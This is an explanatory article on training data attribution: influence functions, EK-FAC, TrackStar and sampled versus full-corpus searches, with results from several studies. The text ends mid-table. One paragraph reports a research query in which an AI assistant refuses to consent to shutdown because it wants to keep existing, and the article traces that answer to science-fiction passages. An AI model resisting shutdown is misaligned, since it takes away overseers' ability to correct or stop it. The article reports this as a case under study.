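# Training data attribution with samples and substitute datasets: how much of a model's behaviour they can explain

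## What training data attribution is and why the full training set is often left out

Training data attribution estimates how much each document in a model's training set contributed to a given behaviour of the model. It is a branch of explainable AI, which studies why machine-learning systems behave as they do. The behaviour may be one sentence from a language model, a wrong label on a photograph, or a general tendency such as declining to answer unanswerable questions.

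Suppose someone asks a language model "What is the diameter of the Moon?" and it replies "3,475 kilometres". *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses this exchange as its running example. The training set might hold an encyclopedia article with the figure, a school worksheet that lists it among others, a forum post that gets it wrong, and millions of pages on other subjects. Attribution gives each document a number, called an influence score, for the query, which here means the question and answer together. A higher score means that the document made the output more likely. According to *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), removing a document should lower the model's confidence in its answer if the document's score is positive and raise it if the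 score is negative.

The direct way to measure a document's effect on a model is to delete the document, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for each of a billion documents would take a billion training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions, a statistical method that estimates this effect without retraining, into deep learning. Most of the methods in later sections derive from it.

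### The influence function

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. The loss, L, measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is high when the model gives low probability to the words that actually come next. The gradient, ∇L, has one entry per parameter, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. The curvature matrix, H, describes how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move, averaged over the whole training set. The higher the curvature in a given direction, the less the parameters can move that way before the model's predictions get noticeably worse on many training documents.

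Now imagine that training has run all the way to the lowest point of the loss. The pulls of all the documents balance, so the average gradient is zero. Give one document a little extra weight, ε. Its extra pull shifts the parameters until the resistance of the other documents stops them, and the shift works out at −ε · H⁻¹ ∇L(document). Multiplying this by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss. With the sign flipped, so that a higher number means a more likely output, the score is:

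influence score = ∇L(query)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(document)

Koh and Liang keep the minus sign because they measure the increase in loss. Removing a document from a set of n documents means setting ε = −1/n, so the formula predicts that the query's loss will rise by the score divided by n.

A toy case with two parameters shows what the middle factor does. Let the query's gradient be (1, 1), document A's gradient (2, 0) and document B's (0, 1). Multiplied directly, A scores 2 and B scores 1. But suppose the curvature is 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second. Dividing by it gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 2, and the ranking flips. The first parameter might govern ordinary word order, which nearly every document holds in place; the second might govern some fact about the Moon that few other documents touch. (Real parameters do not divide up so neatly.)

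Koh and Liang checked that the H⁻¹ factor matters using a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the same label as the test image looked helpful, although many made the correct answer less likely. Koh and Liang also point out that a training document's gradient is large when the model predicts the document badly, so outliers can have a lot of influence.

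This formula uses the training set to compute both H and the document's gradient, and missing data affects the two differently. H is an average over the training set, so a sample can estimate it. Koh and Liang got accurate results from 50,000 random draws on a training set of 55,000 images, and 5,000 draws still identified the most influential images, with more noise. The document's gradient can't be computed without the document, so a sample can't provide scores for documents outside it.

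### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum, that the loss is strictly convex (a bowl with a single lowest point), and that the change in weight is tiny. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, meets the first two conditions, and Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual effects matched closely for it. Neural networks usually meet neither, because developers stop training early to save computation or avoid overfitting, and many different parameter settings fit the data equally well.

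Koh and Liang also tested a harder case, an image network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged. They added damping, a small constant that makes the curvature matrix invertible, and the predicted and actual changes in loss correlated at 0.86. This is encouraging, but they measured the actual changes by training the already trained network for another 30,000 steps with one image removed, which is an easier test than retraining from random parameters.

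How much tougher became clear when Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between the formula and retraining from scratch into five parts:

- the difference between restarting from trained parameters and restarting from random ones
- the damping, which keeps the parameters close to where they were
- training that stopped short of the minimum
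- the straight-line approximation to a curved response
- numerical error in handling H⁻¹

The first three accounted for most of the gap. The formula gives a good estimate, they found, of what happens when the trained model is nudged away from one document while its other predictions stay roughly the same. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models of up to 52 billion parameters and validated their scores against this effect. They leave open how well it represents the training process that people want to understand. So a high score for the encyclopedia article does not by itself show that a model trained without it would get the Moon's diameter wrong.

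Recent evidence is mixed. In *dattri-LLM*, a software library for attribution, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) continued training GPT-2 on 512 short sequences, then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out one sequence each time. Estimates from a variant of influence that follows the optimiser's individual steps had a correlation of 0.845 with the resulting changes in loss. However, the repeated runs kept everything else identical, and the dataset was tiny.

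In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that attribution performed much worse under more realistic fine-tuning (further training on example questions and answers). They took four language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and ranked the fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on abstention, which means declining to answer when no reliable answer exists. They then deleted the 2.5% of examples at either end of the ranking, or doubled their weight, and trained again. The effects were unstable and sometimes ran opposite to the prediction. But rewriting the answers to the same questions to encourage or discourage abstention moved behaviour in the intended direction, and further than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. The scores had identified examples that could change the models' behaviour, but they didn't predict what deleting those examples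 would do.

### Causing an answer and supporting it

Worledge and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attribution. A contributive source helped to cause the output, while a corroborative source shows that the output is correct and need not be in the training data. For example, a fact sheet published after training ended can support the figure of 3,475 kilometres for the Moon's diameter, but the model cannot have learned the figure from it. The model might have learned to answer such questions with a number and a unit from a table of planetary diameters that omits the Moon, but that table is not evidence for the Moon's diameter. A source is of both kinds in cases of memorisation, where a training text matches the output word for word and also has a high influence score.

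Text search finds documents that support a model's output. BM25, a standard formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query. It uses no model, so it has no information about what a particular model learned. Yet *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. Many of these benchmarks check whether a method ranks known supporting examples first. Where those examples are documents that state the fact, a win for BM25 is weak evidence about causes, because the test measures what text search is good at. Tests based on the linear datamodeling score, which a later section covers, instead compare a method's predictions with the behaviour of models retrained on random subsets of the data.

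### Why researchers leave data out

The first reason is the amount of computation required. Researchers can compute the query's half of the formula, H⁻¹∇L(query), once and reuse it. The other half requires a gradient for every candidate document, and each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, about the same work as training on that document once. Grosse and colleagues used each document's gradient for dozens of queries at a time and still searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus (the general text on which a language model first trains). They acknowledge that they probably missed sequences more influential than the ones they show.

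Storage is a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues note that a single gradient can hold billions of entries. For a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes per entry, each document's gradient takes up 14 gigabytes. A corpus of one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), cut into pieces of 512 tokens, has about two billion pieces, and their uncompressed gradients would fill some 27 exabytes. In practice, researchers compress gradients by random projection, which replaces a long list of numbers with a much shorter one that roughly preserves the products between lists. With this kind of compression, Liu and colleagues ran attribution for a model with 110 billion parameters on four H200 graphics processors. Each of those benchmark runs covered 512 sequences, or about 260,000 tokens. The size of the corpus remains an obstacle even as the size of the model becomes less of one.

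The second reason is that developers of leading commercial models generally keep their training documents secret and describe the data only in broad terms. They do this because careful curation is a competitive advantage, disclosure can invite lawsuits over how they collected the text, and some of the material is private or licensed. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but attribution methods need to score individual documents, which a summary doesn't provide.

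Developers of "open" models often release the parameters but not the pretraining data. Luo and colleagues studied four models from the OLMo, Qwen and Gemma families. Anyone can download the parameters of all four, but only OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with its pretraining corpus. Luo and colleagues could score every fine-tuning example because they ran the fine-tuning themselves. When Gemma responded differently from the others, they could suggest a difference in pretraining data as the reason, but they could not inspect Gemma's corpus to check.

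Researchers have four ways around these obstacles. The first is to score a sample of the real training set. A random 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing the single most influential document, but if a thousand documents state the Moon's diameter, it should include about ten of them. The second is to shortlist documents from the real corpus with a text search and compute gradients only for those. This sample is biased, and Worledge and colleagues observe that such filtering applies a corroborative criterion, similarity to the query, before the causal calculation begins. The third is to use a substitute dataset, made of documents from another source that resemble the training data or have a similar effect. This is possible because the formula produces a score for any text, whether or not the model trained on it. The fourth is to keep the real data but compute scores on a proxy model, usually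 a smaller one trained on the same documents.

### What the explanation is for

Whether any of these is good enough depends on the purpose. Someone may want to identify the responsible document, as with the encyclopedia article, or only the kind of data responsible, such as astronomy reference pages. They may want to predict what a change to the data would do before paying for a training run. Or they may want to credit or audit sources, for example to pay an author or to establish that a company used a particular archive. Substitution seems least acceptable for this last purpose, because it concerns particular owners and texts.

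Evidence on what practitioners want is limited. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, interviewed 10 people who work with machine learning outside academia, in fields such as health care and autonomous vehicles. None had heard of training data attribution. Those who build models saw more use for it, mainly in debugging, than those who only use them. The researchers then surveyed 31 model developers, who worked through two hypothetical debugging tasks, one on bird photographs and one on credit scoring, and chose what information they wanted about an error.

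In 64% of cases, participants asked for ten training examples, the maximum offered, and nobody asked for fewer than three. They showed no clear preference between seeing the effect of removing data, giving it more weight or changing its label. Nobody chose the classic question in the research literature, how the loss changes when one example is removed. Participants far more often wanted to know what kind of data the training set lacked, which scores for existing documents address only indirectly. The study was small, the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and neither task involved a language model, so the results only hint at what developers want. Still, they suggest that developers may find a description of the kind of data responsible more useful than the name of one document, which is encouraging for anyone working from a sample of the training data.

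Each purpose needs its own evidence. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a position paper without new experiments, set out five questions that attribution research tends to run together. In condensed form:

| Question | Evidence it needs | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution estimates for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the same data would be useful in later training |
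| What might explain the contribution? | Inspection of content, wording and structure, including rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on the pattern that readers see |
| Does the relationship predict unseen outcomes? | Predictions checked against evidence that played no part in making them | Whether a forecast of scores also forecasts the effect of changing the data |
| Does a change to the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and includes its side effects | Whether the reasoning behind the change was right, and whether it works elsewhere |
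| How do the data shape the model's computation? | A separately validated account linking data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data to choose next |

Matlin and colleagues add that removing a document, reweighting it and replacing part of the data mixture are three different changes, so an estimate for one does not carry over to another. They illustrate the table with a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues, who traced toxic output in a model of 160 million parameters back to its training text. The researchers had the full training set and a score for every document in it, but removing the top-scoring 10% of documents cut toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half of the documents cut it by a third, but also made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. The problem was scoring whole documents, which mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in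 harmless text. When the researchers penalised the small share of tokens that mattered, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten.

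## Attribution over a whole pretraining corpus: an 8-billion-parameter model and C4

If a search of only part of the training data finds nothing convincing, the right document may be in the part that nobody searched. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues avoided this problem for one model in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model only on C4, a public collection of English web text with 365 million passages and about 160 billion tokens, and then scored every passage for thousands of queries. Earlier partial searches on models with billions of parameters, such as the one by Grosse and colleagues, had handled fewer than 100 queries.

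### How TrackStar scores a passage

Their method, TrackStar, turns each passage into a list of 65,536 numbers that any later query can reuse. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the passage, for every parameter except those in the embedding layer, which converts tokens into numbers. For a query, only the loss on the answer counts.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size. The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, already tracks these sizes during training. Without this step, a few parameters with habitually large gradients could dominate every comparison.
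3. Compress the gradient by random projection, from about 8 billion entries to 65,536.
4. Correct for curvature, with a matrix R, estimated from the compressed gradients, in place of H.
5. Scale the result to length 1.
6. Store it. To answer a query, put the query through the first five steps and multiply the result by every stored list.

If g is the compressed gradient, the score is:

score = u(query) · u(passage), where u = R^(−1/2) g / ‖R^(−1/2) g‖

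Without the division by length, this is the influence function again, with the curvature correction split evenly between the two sides.

When Chang and colleagues estimated R from training passages alone, the top results were often passages that matched the form of the question, such as "is located in the following country", regardless of the fact being asked about. So they blended in a second matrix, computed from the queries: R = λ·R(queries) + (1 − λ)·R(training). They set λ to 0.99 for C4, which damps roughly the thousand directions that the queries have most in common and leaves the rest mostly unchanged.

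Scaling to length 1 matters more than anything else in the recipe. Suppose the query's list is (1, 0), a long, rambling web page has (6, 8) and a short, relevant one has (2, 0). Multiplied directly, the long page scores 6 and the short one 2. After scaling, they score 0.6 and 1. The scaled score favours passages whose effect on the query is large relative to their overall effect on the model, so it no longer estimates how much the query's loss would change if the passage were removed.

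### The cost of searching everything

The finished index takes up 87 terabytes, or about a quarter of a megabyte per passage. The search covered all the data, but compression discarded some detail about each passage, which reduced accuracy somewhat. Scores for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at 65,536 dimensions, where Chang and colleagues stopped because of memory limits.

Chang and colleagues don't report how much computation it took to build the index. But the gradients alone take about as much computation as one pass of training, and the model trained on C4 twice, so building the index took at least about half as much as the original training run.

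In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) took about 68 hours on one H200 graphics processor to build a gradient index for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, each cut off at 1,024 tokens. At that speed, indexing C4 would take at least 200 days on the same processor, or two days on a hundred of them. A large company could afford this, but most university groups could not. Most of the computation goes into building the index, since each new query needs only one more gradient and a pass over the index.

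### Two tests

Chang and colleagues tested the rankings on 5,415 facts from T-REx, a dataset that links facts to Wikipedia sentences stating them. Each query was a prompt plus the correct answer, for example "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". The model answered about 71% of the prompts correctly. For the rest, the researchers were searching for the causes of an answer the model did not give.

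One test checks whether the top passages state the fact. A separate language model made this judgement, and a manual check of 200 of its verdicts found about one in eight to be wrong. Recall is the share of facts stated by at least one of the top ten passages. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all facts, of 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact, so first place counts as 1, second as 0.5 and tenth as 0.1.

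The other test, called tail-patch, measures whether the top passages affect the model's predictions. Retraining the model without each passage was impractical, so Chang and colleagues added data instead. They train the finished model for one further step on a single retrieved passage and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer. They do this for each of the top ten passages, starting again from the finished model each time, and average the results.

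The results for the whole of C4 were:

| Method | MRR | Recall in top 10 | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83% |
| Gecko (similarity of meaning, from a text-embedding model) | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54% |
| Gradients multiplied directly | 0.003 | 0.015 | +0.04% |
| Gradients scaled to length 1 | 0.252 | 0.393 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |

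The two middle gradient methods include the optimiser correction but not R. Multiplying gradients directly, much as several earlier methods did, was almost useless at this scale because long, irrelevant passages with large gradients ranked highest.

The researchers had also run a comparison that needed less compute, using 19.6 million single Wikipedia sentences from T-REx. These were a substitute dataset, since the model had trained on web passages and not on those sentences as separate documents. As with C4, BM25 did better on recall (0.773 against 0.496 for TrackStar) and TrackStar did better on the tail-patch test (+0.90% against +0.41% for BM25). The tail-patch scores were less than half as large as those on C4.

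This test also exposed a problem with small candidate sets. TRAK, an influential gradient method from 2023, had done well at fact tracing when it had to pick the right sentences from among about 300 wrong ones per fact. Chang and colleagues reproduced this result, with an MRR of 0.401. When they gave TRAK all 19.6 million sentences, its MRR fell to 0.001. They attribute most of the drop to the lack of length scaling and to the way TRAK converts its gradients. Both faults can be fixed, but neither had shown up in the small test. A sample of a training set also contains fewer wrong candidates than the whole, so a method may look better on a sample than it would on the full set.

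### Why stating a fact and moving the model come apart

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability about two and a half times as much as BM25's did. Chang and colleagues conclude that the passages that support a fact are often not the ones that most influence the model's prediction. Their best evidence is the Wikipedia test, where even the sentences that T-REx lists as stating the fact scored only +0.52%, compared with +0.90% for TrackStar's passages. Rewording the prompts in two ways did not change the pattern.

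The tail-patch test favours gradient methods over BM25, which has no access to the model. Training one step on a passage moves the parameters by roughly −η∇L(passage), where η is the step size, and this lowers the query's loss by about η∇L(query) · ∇L(passage). Gradient methods rank passages by almost the same product.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence on how much this matters by comparing tail-patch scores on GPT-2 with the linear datamodeling score, which relies on actual retraining. The two scores agreed closely across gradient methods. The one method that did not use gradients, which ranks documents by the similarity of the model's internal representations, was the outlier. Although they used a variant of the tail-patch test that trains on all the top documents in one batch, and did not include BM25, a tail-patch comparison between TrackStar and BM25 deserves less trust than one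 between TrackStar and another gradient method.

However, the advantage isn't purely circular. If it were, multiplying gradients directly should have done very well, but it scored +0.04%, which surprised Chang and colleagues. Length scaling and the blended matrix rank passages with broad effects on the model lower, and some of these passages might be expected to have large effects on the answer. Removing them raised tail-patch scores, which the researchers take as a sign that most of them were noise.

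A tail-patch score is also unsuitable for some purposes because it measures the effect of training the finished model on a passage again, whereas attribution concerns the effect the passage had the first time. The two could differ a lot for a fact that the model learned early and now predicts confidently. Matlin and colleagues make the same distinction when they warn that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next.

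Tests with actual retraining exist only for much smaller models. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) released the first open-source version of TrackStar and tested it on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, by retraining the model 400 times on subsets of the data. TrackStar's linear datamodeling score was 0.184. EK-FAC, the method Grosse and colleagues used, scored 0.257 without compression, and MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run, scored 0.983. On a similar task, Li and colleagues measured 0.262 for TrackStar with 575 gibibytes of storage and 0.134 with 36. TrackStar's scores are low at least partly because of compression, and neither group tested it on facts, which it was designed for.

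### Influential passages that do not state the fact

For facts that C4 mentions between 100 and 1,000 times, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. Another 40% at least partly matched one of the names in it. Chang and colleagues read through the rest and found several kinds of passage:

- **Associations with a name.** For the prompt that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage is a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia. The next is a comment on a song whose title contains both "Addis Ababa" and "Alemayehu". The model may not know about the man at all and may be guessing from his name.
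- **The same relation with other names.** For "Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney", the top passage explains that Gerlaw City takes its name from Robert Gerlaw.
- **A step in an inference.** For the native language of the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage gives his birthplace as Amsterdam. It never mentions Dutch, but it makes Dutch a good guess.
- **Noise.** For the city where Cadillac began, the top passage advertises a podcast about comics and nostalgia. Another query with the answer "English" returned a page that repeats the word over and over.

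The first three kinds are plausible causes that a text search for the fact would tend to miss. If the model answers "Addis Ababa" because of the name Alemayehu, many documents may have made that guess likely without any single one teaching it the answer. A sample or a substitute dataset with similar names could then explain the answer about as well as the full corpus does. This reading is plausible, but it rests on a few examples, and Chang and colleagues did not remove these passages and retrain. *Under the Influence* (2026), discussed in a later section, runs controlled tests on small models.

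The passages that TrackStar ranked highest stated the fact more often as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and also as training went on. This may mean that better models rely more on documents that contain the answer. But the top passages stated the fact less often for the most frequent facts, those with more than 10,000 mentions. Some of these "facts" are artefacts of the dataset, such as which country "City" is in, and the model may have learned others so early that they leave little gradient at the end of training.

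For 28.5% of the answers marked wrong, at least one of the search's top passages supported the model's answer, often because the answer key was too narrow. For example, Ricky Gervais is both an actor and a comedian, but the model answered "actor" and the key had only "comedian".

### Errors that missing data cannot explain

TrackStar's top ten included a passage stating the fact for 51.5% of facts, compared with 84.5% for BM25. So for at least 33% of the facts, the index included a C4 passage stating the fact, but TrackStar ranked ten or more others above it. Missing data can't explain these cases, so either the other passages had more influence or TrackStar's scores were wrong.

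*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* gives strong evidence that wrong scores are part of the answer. Its researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that the model could have learned them only from known documents. They then gave each method every fine-tuning document. TrackStar recovered less than 35% of the responsible documents in every setting. TRAK recovered about 90% when each fact had one responsible document, but under 10% when each had 50. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the unusual names in the invented facts.

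The main fault was in how the methods combine tokens. In the standard loss, each token's gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to that token. Once the model has learned a fact, p is close to 1 for the token that states it, so that token contributes very little compared with the rest of the document. Dropping this factor and averaging the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised TrackStar's recall by 35 percentage points on average. Chang and colleagues had tried gradients without the factor, but they multiplied it back in afterwards, and their results barely changed.

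It is unclear how much the same repair would help on C4, where passages are messier and the model learned each fact amid billions of other tokens. But the repair makes the gap between BM25 and TrackStar harder to interpret, because some of the gap probably reflects how the model learned and some reflects a flaw in the scores.

If a search of a sample or substitute dataset finds no document that states a fact, the document may be in the data that wasn't searched, but the C4 result shows that the method might have missed it even with the full corpus. A fairer check is to run the same method on a model whose full training set is available, measure how often it fails there, and attribute only the additional failures to missing data.

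### Full-corpus searches since TrackStar

Later work has mostly extended either the model or the corpus, but not both. Li and colleagues reduced storage by a factor of up to 20 and indexed gradients for a model with 70 billion parameters, nearly nine times the size of Chang and colleagues' largest. But their index covered only 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, and they leave validation at pretraining scale to future work. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses models of about 67 million parameters and about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, a scale small enough to score everything, delete sentences and retrain.

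The largest complete search, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), doesn't use gradients. It finds word-for-word matches between a model's response and its entire training set, which for one OLMo model contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so looking up a phrase is much like looking up a word in a dictionary. The tool then keeps the longest and most unusual matches and ranks the documents with BM25. Tracing a response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

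The developers caution users against treating the matches as causes of the output, and the C4 results support that caution. The developers also describe influence functions as intractable for trillions of tokens. With TrackStar's compression, an index of those 3.2 billion documents would take up about 750 terabytes, which is large but possible to store. Computing the gradients is the greater obstacle.

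## Attribution over a sample of the training data

C4 is small enough to score in full, as Chang and colleagues did. But developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so researchers studying such models have usually scored a sample. Two studies did this with the same method. Grosse and colleagues scored 5 to 10 million sequences for four research models at Anthropic, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, scored 5 million documents for two models from Cohere. They wanted to find out whether a model solves simple maths problems by recalling worked answers from its training data or by applying a general procedure.

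### How EK-FAC approximates the curvature

The influence function needs the inverse of the curvature matrix H, which has a row and a column for every parameter. A single layer that turns 4,096 inputs into 16,384 outputs has about 67 million parameters, so its part of H alone would have 4.5 quadrillion entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes this manageable in four steps:

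1. Replace H with a related matrix, G, which treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. G never has negative curvature, even if training stopped short of a minimum. Then add damping, λ.
2. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own, much smaller matrix.
3. Split each layer's matrix into two factors. A layer's gradient is a product of the signals entering the layer and the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC treats these two as independent, so it needs only one matrix for the inputs (17 million entries in the example) and one for the outputs (268 million).
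4. Correct the result. The two factors define a set of directions in parameter space. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the curvature along each one afresh, which takes one number per parameter.

Along these directions, dividing by the curvature is ordinary division, as in the earlier toy case with two parameters. If qᵢ and dᵢ are the query's and the document's gradients along direction i, and Λᵢ is the curvature there, then:

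influence score = Σᵢ qᵢ dᵢ / (Λᵢ + λ)

Both groups applied this only to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed, so the scores leave out any effect a document had on the model through those layers.

Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of computation, but researchers do it only once per model. Ruis and colleagues used a sample of 100,000 documents to estimate about 70 billion numbers for the smaller model and 320 billion for the larger. The usual alternative, an iterative method called LiSSA, needs a separate run for every query, often with thousands of steps. In tests by Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster.

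### Shortlisting by word search

The remaining cost is computing the gradient of every candidate document. Grosse and colleagues estimated that this would cost millions of dollars for a whole pretraining corpus, for models of the time. Their first solution was to rank the training sequences for each query with a variant of BM25, a text-search method, and compute gradients for only the top 10,000.

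In this variant, each token that a sequence shares with the query adds about log(C/n) to its score, where C is the number of sequences in the corpus and n is the number that contain the token. A shared token found in 1% of sequences adds about 4.6, more than six times the 0.7 added by one found in half of them.

Grosse and colleagues warn that shortlisting sequences by the words they share with the query biases the results considerably. If two queries have different influential sequences, the model may have learned the two answers from different data, or the search may only have matched different words. The shortlist also leaves out sequences that resemble the query in meaning but not in wording, and these are some of the most interesting.

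In one query, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses because it would like to go on existing and learning. For the model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential sequence in the unfiltered data was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks why the crew cannot stay. Another influential sequence described a man close to death in a desert, facing a snake. Both share a theme with the query but few of its words. The most influential sequence from the shortlist was instead an account of chronic illness, told as an argument between parts of the body.

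For the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences shared little with the query beyond words such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. Grosse and colleagues repeatedly found that the most influential sequences share wording with the query in small models and themes in large ones. If so, a shortlist based on shared words will miss more of the influential sequences as models grow.

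Ruis and colleagues, who did not use a shortlist, also found influential documents in a different language from the question, which a word search would tend to rank low. For an English question about the world's tallest mountain, one such document was a Portuguese news report about a young climber on Everest. They found 12 such cases across the two models, and probably missed most of the others because they noticed foreign-language answers only when a keyword matched.

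### Scanning a random sample

The second solution was to score a large random sample without any filter, using each document's gradient for many queries at once. Grosse and colleagues compressed each query gradient so that hundreds could fit in memory, and the compression barely changed the scores.

The researchers chose the size of the random sample by comparing it with the shortlist. For each query, they estimated how many random sequences they would have to score to find ten as influential as the shortlist's top ten. The estimate was about 5 million for most queries, and they scanned at least 10 million in most of their later experiments. This is a sensible way to check that the random sample is no worse than the shortlist, but it doesn't show how many more influential sequences remain in the rest of the corpus.

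Grosse and colleagues then measured how concentrated influence was. For most queries, the 500 highest scores out of 5 million followed a power law, a distribution in which a few values are far larger than the rest. For three queries, including the one about shutdown, the fitted curves were so heavy-tailed that their variance was infinite. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. They call this a crude measure and suspect that it understates the concentration, because it counts small positive scores that negative ones might cancel out.

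These figures can mislead, since 1% of 5 million is still 50,000 sequences. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence to the training set would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence reached 1 for any of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted. The probability of producing a long response word for word is so low that a few such increases would explain very little of how the model came to produce it. They conclude that the responses they examined came from many sequences together rather than from memorising a few. That seems right for the sequences they scanned, but a sample is least reliable about the extreme end of the distribution, where a few very influential sequences would be.

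### Facts and procedures in 5 million documents

Ruis and colleagues had a similar sample but a more specific question. They went through the training data in order and drew six documents at random from each batch, so the sample has roughly the same mix as the full training set and covers every stage of training. Each document has 512 tokens, which makes about 2.5 billion tokens in all. For every trillion tokens in the full set, this is a 0.25% sample. (*Under the Influence* follows their approach, with samples of 5 million sentences, in its controlled tests.)

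The researchers studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as one about the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, for which it wrote out its steps. For the reasoning questions, both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The 7B model also did two-step arithmetic, and the 35B model also solved linear equations. The researchers chose reasoning tasks on which the model got at least 80% of 100 trial questions right, and factual questions of which it got half right.

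If a model recalls worked answers, each question should have its own influential documents. If it applies a procedure, the same documents should matter for every question of the same type. To find out which was the case, Ruis and colleagues took each pair of questions and correlated the scores of all 5 million documents. They then counted how many pairs of the same type had a higher correlation than any found between that type and other kinds of question:

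| Type of question | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 120 of 190 pairs | 138 of 190 pairs |
| Two-step arithmetic | 84 of 190 pairs | not tested |
| Linear equations | not tested | 34 of 190 pairs |
| Factual | 5 of 780 pairs | 0 of 780 pairs |

Slope questions clearly share influential documents, which factual questions hardly ever do. Some of this overlap comes from wording and layout. Two of the 7B model's slope solutions gave the same answer, −22, with different line breaks, and had a correlation of 0.55. Two of the 35B model's solutions differed only in their numbers and had a correlation of 0.89. Ruis and colleagues attribute most of the correlation for linear equations to such surface features.

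However, surface features cannot be the whole explanation for slopes. As a control, the researchers wrote questions that looked similar but needed no calculation, for example by stating the slope and then asking for it. With the 7B model, one of these had an average correlation of 0.05 with the real slope questions, compared with 0.32 among the real slope questions.

The shared documents are also relevant to the questions. Formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. A worksheet on the order of operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, many of them about programming, were 50 to 62 times as common among the top 50 documents for reasoning questions as in the training data. They were also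 overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely, so adding more of them would not necessarily help.

Scores for individual documents call for caution, because the 7B model's scores and the 35B model's scores for the same documents had an average correlation of only 0.02 over 36 questions that both models answered. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the larger model relies on very different data. Errors in the scores could also contribute, since the 35B model's top document for one slope question was a page about a lunar eclipse in 1946.

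### Were the answers in the sample?

For the factual questions, a document stating the answer appeared among the top 500 in 55% of cases for the 7B model and 30% for the 35B model, which was asked more obscure questions. For the reasoning questions, the researchers found the answer only twice for the 7B model, both times with the steps spread over separate documents, and never for the 35B model.

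An answer can be missing from the top 500 because the model did not depend on documents that state it, because the scores are wrong, or because the sample contains no such document. Ruis and colleagues partly checked the last possibility by searching a random subset of the 5 million documents, using keywords and a larger language model. The counts below are of documents, not questions, and "high-ranking" means in the top 0.02%, or about 1,000 documents:

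| | Documents found | Of these, high-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, full answer to a factual question | 73 | 35 |
| 7B, answer to a reasoning step | 43 | 9 |
| 35B, full answer to a factual question | 17 | 15 |
| 35B, answer to a reasoning step | 7 | 4 |

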